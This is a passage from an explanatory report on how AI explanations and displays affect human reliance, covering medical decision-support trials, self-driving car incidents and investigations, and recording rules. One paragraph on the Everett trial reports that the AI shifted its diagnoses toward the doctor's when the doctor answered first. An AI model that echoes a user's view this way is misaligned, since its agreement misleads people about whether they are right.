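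Written explanations can show how findings fit together, which a heat map cannot, but they can also connect true findings to a false conclusion. Such explanations misled some of the doctors in Kayser's study and many of the lay participants in Xu's. Adding a heat map to the text helped Kayser's doctors, perhaps because they could compare the text with it.

Whether a persuasive explanation raises or lowers a person's overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In Xu's lay experiment, compared with showing confidence alone, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 83% of the time, so per 1,000 images, written reasons would add about 40 correct answers where it was right and lose about 11 where it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written reasons would lower their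 overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, similarly told Zewe that the lay participants improved overall because they relied on a model that happened to be very good.

An explanation is therefore more likely to look successful when the model is more accurate. The explanations in Spitzer's and Xu's trials were written by GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which are now old. A newer model would probably give fewer wrong diagnoses, so its written reasons would raise average accuracy further. But its explanations for the remaining wrong diagnoses might also be more convincing, and none of these trials tested that.

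We also don't know how much of this applies in ordinary clinics. Only two of the 45 studies in the review took place in an ordinary clinic, and only one study examined how clinicians' use of AI changed over time. Researchers usually make the AI wrong in a sixth to a third of cases to get enough errors to study. A doctor whose program is wrong once in a hundred cases has much less reason to read each explanation closely. But a doctor in a clinic can examine and question the patient, which could expose an error that neither the image nor the explanation reveals.

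## Who can use an explanation from a self-driving car, and for what?

A doctor can usually take a few minutes to study an explanation before making a decision. On the road, the time available to study an explanation and the possible responses to it depend on who receives it.

| Who receives the explanation | Time to use it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a driverless taxi | Seconds | Ask the car to pull over, or avoid the service in future |
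| Driver supervising an assistance system | Seconds | Brake, steer or accelerate |
| Remote assistant helping a stopped car | As long as the car can safely wait | Answer the car's question |
| Engineer | Days or weeks | Change the software in every car |
| Crash investigator | Months | Establish the cause and recommend changes |

Only the driver and the remote assistant can correct an error as it happens. A passenger can ask the car to pull over, but it will usually do so too late to prevent a crash. Engineers and investigators can only prevent later crashes.

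### Passengers who hear a wrong explanation

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car handling situations such as a flat tyre, a cyclist on a suburban street and another car running a red light. As the car acted, an explanation appeared on its dashboard and a computer voice read it aloud.

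Each participant saw nine situations three times. The driving was identical each time, but the explanation changed. For example, when the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A slightly wrong version gave a cyclist as the reason instead. In a badly wrong version, the car also announced that it was merging right.

After each video, participants chose whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control themselves. The researchers converted this choice to a scale from 0 to 10 to match their other questions, so an average of 3.65 means people chose the car 36.5% of the time.

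| Average score (0 to 10) | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |
| Comfort in relying on it | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People disliked the wrong explanations and also thought the car drove worse. Their confidence fell further when the car announced an action that would have caused a crash.

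Lay people could spot these errors because they could see the road. Someone who hears "cyclist" and sees a pedestrian knows the explanation is wrong, whereas the lay people judging moles could not tell whether an asymmetrical mole was dangerous. But noticing a wrong explanation is different from noticing wrong driving. The car drove correctly in every situation the researchers kept (they dropped three after finding that it had not), so participants who chose to take control were rejecting a sound decision, which is underreliance as defined in this report.

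A real service would probably lose less trust than the experiment suggests. Two-thirds of the explanations were wrong, and participants saw the same situation three times, which made the errors stand out. The participants were also young (average age under 24) and in no danger. Their general trust in self-driving cars was about the same after the experiment as before it. Because every video came with an explanation, the study can't show whether an accurate explanation is better than none.

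### Is the loss of trust justified?

Serious driving errors are rare, so a few good manoeuvres are weak evidence of how safe a car is. A wrong explanation could be a sign of a fault that has not yet caused an accident. It may therefore be reasonable to think less of a car's driving after a wrong explanation, even if the driving has not changed.

If a car's explanation calls a pedestrian a cyclist, whether the car is less safe depends on where the mistake arose. If the perception software made the mistake, the software that plans the path may be relying on it too, and could predict that the pedestrian will move much faster than they will. If the perception was correct and only the software that writes the explanation was wrong, the mistake doesn't make the car less safe. The second possibility is realistic, since tests of current driving models found that their written reasons often have little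 influence on the path.

Suppose one car in 20 has a perception fault, and cars with the fault name the wrong kind of road user in half their explanations. Other cars do so in a tenth of theirs, because the software that writes the explanations is poor. After a passenger hears one wrong explanation, the chance that the car has the fault rises from 5% to about 21%. The passenger would have good reason to be more cautious, although the car still probably wouldn't have the fault. If the fault doesn't affect the explanations, the chance stays at 5% however many mistakes the passenger hears.

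Passengers don't know whether a car's explanation and driving systems are connected, so losing some trust after a wrong explanation is reasonable. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation and the driving, to reassure riders that the car can still drive when its explanation is wrong. They acknowledge that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected. Passengers could also trust a car because its explanations are accurate, even though that may not be evidence that it drives safely.

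A passenger can do more with an explanation when the car has stopped. Someone who learns that the taxi is waiting for an ambulance to pass can stay seated, while someone who learns that it has broken down in a live traffic lane may need to get out or call for help. In both cases, the passenger needs to know what is happening, but doesn't need to know how the software reached its decision.

### Seconds for a supervising driver

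A supervising driver, unlike a passenger, can override the car, but a spoken explanation takes up much of the time they have to do it. At 150 words a minute, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes nearly three seconds. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 80 metres in that time.

In an early simulator experiment, published in 2015, Koo and colleagues tested messages about what a car was doing (such as braking), why (such as an obstacle ahead), or both. According to Kaufman and colleagues, people drove more safely when they received both but preferred to hear only why, so their preferences, like those of doctors, were a poor guide to what helped them.

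These messages explained actions the car was already taking correctly. A driver needs help most when the software has failed to recognize a hazard, but the software may then have nothing useful to explain. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

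*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
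| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary and not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system recognized an emergency but held back braking for one second |
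| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The system had detected the pedestrian when the car was about 110 metres away, but the operator had no way of knowing this. A tablet in the car displayed the route and the car's movement, and let the operator report unusual events. It required no response from her during the last 19 minutes of the trip. Uber had designed the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and the system gave no alert when the delay began.

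Six seconds before the car hit the woman, the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone. She looked up again about one second before the impact, started to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

If the tablet had displayed a faithful explanation throughout, it would have shown a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object that was not in the car's path for the first four seconds. An operator who believed this would have had less reason to brake. The explanation would have become alarming only 1.2 seconds before the impact, leaving someone who took one second to react with 0.2 seconds to brake.

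A better message to the operator would have been that the system could not identify something ahead. The system kept reclassifying the object, which could have triggered this warning several seconds before the crash. But software may also reclassify many harmless objects, such as bushes and parked bicycles, and operators who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

A conventional warning would have given the operator more time than an explanation of the system's conclusions. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted a system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started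 to brake 1.4 seconds before. Even if the operator did nothing, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the car's video suggested. Watching the road can matter more for a supervising driver than anything the system displays, and a screen full of explanations could distract the driver from the road.

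### A remote assistant's wrong answer

Some driverless taxis can contact a person in a remote centre when they need help. This remote assistant gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. If the car has stopped in a safe place, the assistant may have enough time to study the situation.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended to make other drivers wait. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo driverless taxi approached from the opposite direction and correctly stopped. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody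 was hurt.

Here the usual roles were reversed, because a person gave the car wrong advice and the car followed it. The car had been right to stop, but its software had no effective way to reject the wrong answer once it received it.

An explanation from the car might have helped the assistant, because the question alone contained no evidence about whether the signals were active. If the car had also sent a close-up of the stop arm, the assistant could have checked the answer at a glance. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe which images the assistant had or how long the assistant looked at them, so we can't tell whether the problem was missing evidence, a poor view or carelessness.

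Five human drivers also made the mistake of passing the bus while it was stopped. One of them passed in the lane beside the Waymo car before the assistant answered, which might have made the road look clear on a video feed.

Waiting would have caused very little inconvenience. A system could require a second person to confirm any answer that would lead the car to pass a possible school bus, or it could wait until the bus moved off. A driver at 100 kilometres an hour can rarely do either.

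### What investigators learn from a log

After a crash, investigators can ask "why" repeatedly and check each answer against recorded data. The Tempe recordings included the car's speed, the objects it detected, how it classified them, the paths it predicted for them and the actions it planned. There were also videos of the road and the operator, and a record of everything that appeared on the tablet.

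The investigators could use these data, with information about the software's design, to trace the failure back:

1. The car did not brake hard because the software would not apply maximum braking if that could only reduce the force of a crash and not prevent it.
2. It could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits because it had recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.
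3. It recognized the emergency late because it kept predicting that the woman would stay out of its path.
4. Its predictions were wrong because it discarded the history of her movement whenever it changed her classification.
5. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Each step points to something an engineer can change. A log of classifications is also more reliable evidence than a sentence written by a driving model, because Uber's planning software used those classifications. If a system goes directly from camera images to a path, its log may contain the images and the path but no equivalent record of why the images led to that path.

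Investigators still need to verify a log from the company they are investigating. The NTSB compared Uber's data with separate recordings from Volvo's control modules and found that the two matched on the car's motion. However, the Volvo modules stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data, and investigators could not use them to confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman.

The recordings also helped investigators check the operator's account. She said her personal phone had been in her bag and she had been looking at the tablet just before the crash. But the video showed her taking a phone from a backpack before the drive and placing it low in the centre console. She had not touched the tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash, and she looked down 23 times in the last three. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

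It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of its operators. Investigators had to learn about that culture from interviews, company policies and training records because sensors could not record it. Even a complete log of the car's behaviour would therefore have explained only part of the crash.

### The word "engaged"

The fatal crash in Katy, Texas, shows how one correct log entry can mislead. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The car's data confirmed that the driver had engaged Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). But the driver had also overridden it, so anyone who saw only the first entry could have wrongly concluded that the software drove into the house.

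NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the data also showed the override and a speed of more than 70 miles an hour (113 kilometres an hour) on a residential street with a limit of 30. The street ended at a junction where the car should have turned right, but it went straight on.

The data show who was controlling the car's speed, but not why the driver pressed the pedal. The driver could have mistaken it for the brake, for example, or sped up on purpose and then lost control. Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the crash when it published its preliminary findings two weeks later.

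Tesla announced the override three days after the crash, when its head of AI wrote on social media that the driver had pressed the pedal fully and was still pressing it after the impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The investigators' data later supported the main claim. But for more than three weeks, the public had only Tesla's account, and the company had an obvious interest in showing that its software was not to blame.

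### Testing a diagnosis by its fix

If an engineer's explanation of a fault is right and complete, removing the cause should stop the fault. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. The company told investigators that the new software would have recognized the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). This supports the diagnosis, but it is Uber's own test, and software that does well on a crash engineers have already studied may not handle a different one.

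Waymo's school bus problem provides a test on public roads. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December, Waymo filed a recall report that covered 3,067 vehicles and contained a detailed diagnosis (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

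Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other vehicles with priority. These features had caused no known trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

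This is a good explanation by engineering standards. It identifies a change, a date and a mechanism, and explains why the problem began when it did. The first known incident occurred on 22 September, shortly after Waymo widely deployed the new release. Engineers identified the cause in October. By 17 November, eight weeks after the first incident, every affected car had an update that prioritized staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of the way.

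But Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported that the update was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

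Waymo's diagnosis may have been correct but incomplete, so the later incidents don't prove it was wrong. In the January incident, the car stopped and waited, then drove on because a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Nothing in the preliminary account suggests that the software had classified the car as blocking the bus. An update that removed the original fault would not have prevented this incident.

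The finding that most incidents came after the fix is also weaker than it sounds, because the period afterwards was much longer. Only eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update. If NHTSA's count covers the following year, it includes perhaps 38 weeks of school. If there had been ten incidents a week before the fix, and the fix prevented three-quarters of them, there would have been 80 incidents before it and 95 after. Most would have come afterwards even though the fix had worked fairly well, and a growing fleet would raise the later count further.

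A fair test would compare how often Waymo cars passed a stopped bus per thousand encounters before and after the update. The public can't make that comparison because NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but a car can pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing a citation, and the period since March includes the summer holidays.

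Even so, NHTSA was right to reopen the matter, because a convincing explanation of one cause can make it easy to stop looking for others. The original diagnosis was plausible, specific and consistent with the dates, but NHTSA still needed evidence from the road to find out whether it covered every cause.

### What the rules require cars to record and tell

Rules on what cars must record mostly serve investigators. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed. Cars with such a system must record each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The record must include the time and, where relevant, the reason, such as the driver overriding the system by steering or braking.

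German law similarly requires highly automated cars to store the time and their position when control passes between the driver and the system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the system develops a technical fault.

The UN regulation also requires the car to show whether the system is on and to give a clear request when the driver must take over, though the request does not have to include a reason. If the driver does not respond, the car must ordinarily wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. That is far longer than the operator had in Tempe, but it helps only if the system detects that the driver must take over.

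In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and submitted the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Such a report alerts the regulator to a crash but doesn't give the people in the car an explanation.

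Recall rules also do little for passengers. Manufacturers normally have to notify a vehicle's owner about a safety defect, but the riders may be customers who have never heard of it. Waymo owns all the cars in its school bus recall, so its report to NHTSA stated that there was no need to notify owners.

A basic record of who was in control would have largely settled the main dispute in Katy by showing that the driver overrode the system. For the Tempe crash, it would have shown that the software was driving and that the operator took the wheel at the last moment, but not that the software had tracked a woman for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian.

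## Which ways of presenting advice help people catch more errors?

Doctors usually see a program's recommendation and the explanation for it at the same time. Designers can instead delay the recommendation, add information about how reliable it is, or leave it out and show only the evidence.

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has had sharp chest pain since a long flight four days ago. She also lifted a heavy suitcase on the trip. She has a blood clot in her lung, but the program suggests a strained muscle. A doctor who follows this advice will send her home with the clot.

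### Deciding before seeing the advice

The program could hide its suggestion until the doctor has entered a diagnosis, so that doctors form their own opinion before seeing the program's. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a suggested rating beside each mammogram and may have adopted it before forming their own.

In the woman's case, the doctor examines her, types "possible clot" and only then sees the program's diagnosis, "strained muscle". To follow the program, the doctor has to give up a diagnosis they have written down. But if the doctor had also typed "strained muscle", the program's agreement would have made them more certain of the wrong diagnosis.

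In *First Interpret It Yourself, Then Turn to the AI*, a Hebrew report from an Israeli health conference, Hadar (2026) describes a new instruction to doctors to make their own interpretation before turning to the AI. Speakers at the conference also warned that trainees could lose their skills and that doctors could end up approving the AI's advice without scrutiny.

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, a pause before a final diagnosis, and a rule that the doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

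The best-known test of forcing devices with AI advice is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with lay volunteers. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), the devices in that experiment reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made one-off decisions. But people often found the most effective devices frustrating, complex or cumbersome, so users' preferences are a poor guide to which design is safest, as they are with explanations.

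Forcing devices do not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 participants judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The devices were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing devices made automation bias worse, and mentions physicians who grow tired of alerts. A doctor who must type a diagnosis before seeing each suggestion can enter the first one that comes to mind.

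### Two orders tested with doctors

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference materials, then saw the AI's analysis and could change their answers.

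The second group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The group that saw the AI first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

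The scores don't show that seeing the AI first is safer, because they don't separate right advice from wrong. The AI scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so following it more would tend to raise their scores. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice added little time. Doctors who did so spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for those who saw the advice first. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew from 57 to 92 seconds.

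In the same trial, the AI unexpectedly appeared to shift its answer towards the doctor's when the doctor decided first. These doctors typed their diagnoses into the same conversation in which the AI then gave its own. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in about 14 of 29 sampled cases, compared with about one of 29 when the AI went first. Its agreement was therefore weaker evidence that the doctor was right than it seemed. If the doctor in the clinic typed "strained muscle", a program like this might agree partly because the doctor had said so. Designers could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

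### How reliable is this particular suggestion?

A program can also report how far to trust its advice. This should help people who follow strong and weak suggestions equally often. For the woman with chest pain, the screen could show any of three figures:

- Overall accuracy: the program is right for 90% of patients.
- Confidence in this case: the program puts the chance of a strained muscle at 94%.
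- Past performance on similar cases: the program was right for 26 of 40 earlier patients with chest pain after a long flight.

The first figure is the same for every patient, so it can't help the doctor decide when to reject the advice. The second varies by patient, but it comes from the program that is making the mistake. Here it would make the doctor more likely to send her home. The third would be a warning, because it compares the program's earlier suggestions with what those patients turned out to have.

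In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tested all three with 272 lay people, who used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each made 40 judgements after ten practice ones, and learned each time whether they had been right. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40.

The researchers produced the figure for similar cases by training a second, readable model on the AI's mistakes. This model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly.

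People without AI were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's prediction scored 79.0%, and those also told that the AI was 80% accurate scored 79.6%, but chance could explain both gains. People who saw the AI's confidence scored 82.5%, and those who saw its accuracy on similar cases scored 81.5%. Both of these groups did significantly better than people without AI and slightly better than the AI alone.

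The researchers chose the cases so that the confidence and similar-case figures were low for half of the AI's errors and misleadingly high for the other half. The table shows participants' odds of following the AI, relative to the odds for participants who saw only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
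|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Confidence in this case | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Overall accuracy raised the odds by about the same amount in every column, as expected from a figure that never changes. Low values of the other two figures helped people reject wrong predictions, but high values made people more likely to follow them. Across all eight errors, neither figure significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People scored higher mainly because they followed right advice more often.

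Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) later presented the study to medical readers in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. They credit the improvement to showing the AI's performance on similar cases, which they call "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original results do not support this. Showing the AI's confidence improved scores just as much, and when the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases followed it more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed it less often than people who saw its confidence, but chance could explain that difference.

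An accuracy figure for similar cases also depends on which cases count as similar. If the program grouped the woman with other patients who had recently flown, it would report 65% accuracy. If it grouped her with patients under 50 who had lifted something heavy, it might report 96%. Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer patients, which makes the figure less certain. If the 65% came from 26 correct answers out of 40, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

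Health workers may also misread such figures. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a program that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and shows a range that should contain the true demand 95% of the time. The nurses and planners who tried it often misinterpreted the ranges, and seeing the ranges made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence is reasonable when a forecast is uncertain, but only if the planner knows what the range means.

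The way an AI words its uncertainty may help people judge when to rely on it. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when it gave its uncertainty as a frequency, such as seven cases in ten.

### Evidence for and against several diagnoses

A recommendation can make a doctor consider only whether to accept it. Miller proposes what he calls evaluative AI, which gives no recommendation and instead shows the evidence for and against each option. For the woman with chest pain, the screen might look like this:

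| Possible diagnosis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Strained muscle | She lifted a heavy suitcase, and pressing on her chest hurts | She is breathless and her pulse is 108 |
| Blood clot in the lung | She took a long flight, is breathless and has a fast pulse | Her legs are not swollen |
| Pneumonia | The pain is worse when she breathes in | She has no fever or cough |

The doctor can check every entry with the patient in front of them. A strain explains the pain but not the breathlessness or the pulse, so the doctor has a reason to order a scan. The program may still rank a strain as most likely, but the doctor can look for a clot without overruling it.

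However, a fixed list can narrow the doctor's attention to the options on it. A partly collapsed lung also causes sharp pain, breathlessness and a fast pulse. If the woman had that instead, even a careful comparison of the three listed diagnoses would lead the doctor to a wrong one. The order of a list also matters. Spitzer's radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis far more often when it headed a list of five than when it appeared alone, though those lists justified each diagnosis rather than giving evidence for and against it.

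One remedy is to let doctors add options. The system in Everett's trial combined the doctor's and the AI's diagnoses in a single table, with the source and a brief critique of each. Doctors could then discuss the table with the AI. In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 had not significantly improved doctors' scores, although the AI alone performed about equally well in both trials. Everett and colleagues conclude that the collaborative design made the difference. That is plausible, but the trials used different doctors and graders, and the systems differed in several ways besides the table.

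Intensive care doctors have tried a wider range of alternatives to a recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud as they chose treatments for complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They decided how much fluid to give and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure, and experts often disagree about both. One screen let the physician select a plan, then showed the patient's predicted risk of needing a second drug under that plan and how often doctors had chosen it for similar patients.

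Some kinds of information helped the physicians resolve contradictions in a case, and others led them to consider alternatives or prefer a particular plan. The study explored how physicians reason and did not measure how many wrong suggestions they caught. That would be hard to measure in sepsis, because a doctor can't know at the time which plan would be best.

Evaluative displays have some support from clinicians, but not yet as a way to catch errors. They also take longer to read than a single diagnosis, and the doctor, rather than the program, has to weigh the evidence.

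### Splitting the advice, or adding reasons

Many programs combine several kinds of information, such as an X-ray, blood results and a written history. A single answer can hide a conflict between these sources. Designers could show what the program would conclude from each source alone, so that a doctor looks more closely when the conclusions differ.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this idea with 240 lay people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each participant judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each price from the photographs alone, from the technical details alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the answer based on both, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw the two separate assessments, half received written reasons, and a quarter received both.

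| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without separate assessments | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| Without written reasons | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With written reasons | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Splitting the advice into two assessments made people worse at rejecting wrong answers. When the two assessments agreed, participants took this as a sign that the combined answer was right. When the assessments disagreed, which is when the display should have been most useful, participants behaved much as they did without it.

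Written reasons did less harm than splitting. They increased how often people followed right advice by nearly as much, and the small drop in how often people rejected wrong advice could be due to chance. But Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of reasons on right and wrong advice, so the experiment does not show that reasons helped people tell the two apart. If these averages held for 1,000 suggestions, reasons would lead people to follow about 35 more right ones and six more wrong ones, while splitting would add about 37 right ones and 15 wrong ones.

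People who saw both the separate assessments and the reasons made the most correct decisions, 66.9% compared with 61.8% for those who saw neither. Yet they would have scored 75% by always following the AI. Participants rejected right advice about twice as often as wrong advice, so most of the lost accuracy came from underreliance.

The researchers also chose the advertisements so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust it more. In a hospital, a suggestion that fits both the X-ray and the blood results is probably more likely to be right, and a doctor who trusts it more may be using the display well. The participants' failure to react to disagreement is therefore more worrying than their reaction to agreement, even though disagreement didn't signal an error in this experiment. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing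 the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling the user what the conflict means for the program's reliability.

Agreement between several AI systems can persuade people in the same way. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 lay people advice from one, three or five simple models, each right 70% of the time, on questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Small panels improved accuracy over a single model, but larger ones did not improve it further. When nearly all the models agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

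A hospital could therefore use a second program to generate objections to the first one's advice. For the woman with chest pain, a single objection of "possible clot" might be enough to make the doctor order a scan. But if the program objected to every suggestion, its objections would soon lose their effect, because they wouldn't help doctors tell wrong suggestions from right ones.

### Correcting a misreading

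People can also read too much into an explanation. Suppose a program gives a patient's low blood pressure a score of +8, and a doctor concludes that treating the blood pressure would lower the risk of death by eight percentage points. The score is only the part of the program's prediction attributed to the low blood pressure. It doesn't show how the prediction would change if the blood pressure changed, let alone what would happen to the patient.

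For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people about three kinds of explanation for decisions on credit card limits. Participants mostly understood what an explanation stated directly, but when they wanted to know something it didn't cover, they often made up an answer without realizing it. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or through an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes.

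The researchers then built a chatbot that first tells the user why the explanation can't answer the question, then provides one that can. The doctor in the example would learn that the score does not describe the effect of treatment, and could see the program's estimate for the same patient with normal blood pressure. In the team's first chatbot, the language model interpreted the question and selected the method, but ordinary software calculated the explanation from the underlying model, which reduces the risk of an invented explanation.

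In an online study of 316 lay people, the new chatbot made participants significantly better at recognizing conclusions that an explanation did not support. The study tested whether they understood the explanations, not whether they caught wrong advice. A doctor could understand a feature score perfectly and still be unable to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. The conversation also takes time and starts only after the doctor asks a question.

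### Programs that give no answer

A program can also abstain by giving no advice on cases it is likely to get wrong and passing them to a person. The simplest version withholds every suggestion whose confidence is below a threshold. People can't over-rely on the withheld suggestions because they never see them.

Suppose a program is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor follows all its suggestions. The program then stops giving suggestions for the 25 patients it is least certain about. It would have been right about 13 of them and wrong about 12, so the doctor now sees 8 wrong suggestions instead of 20 but loses 13 right ones. If the doctor diagnoses 15 of the 25 patients correctly without help, the total number of correct diagnoses rises from 80 to 82. If those patients are also hard for the doctor, who gets only 10 right, the total falls to 77.

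In this example, abstention improves accuracy only if the doctor is right about more than 13 of the 25. Sivaraman and colleagues observe that conventional tools may be less useful in straightforward cases, where the tools are most accurate, and leave users without help on the complex decisions where they want it. A program that abstains on complex cases also leaves the doctor without help, though the doctor at least knows this.

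Abstention also can't prevent errors made with high confidence. The program that diagnosed a strained muscle with 94% confidence would not have abstained, and neither would the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

The person who receives the case must also be able to handle it. The Waymo taxi in Austin appropriately referred the school bus question to a remote assistant, but the assistant gave the wrong answer.

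### Tired doctors and busy shifts

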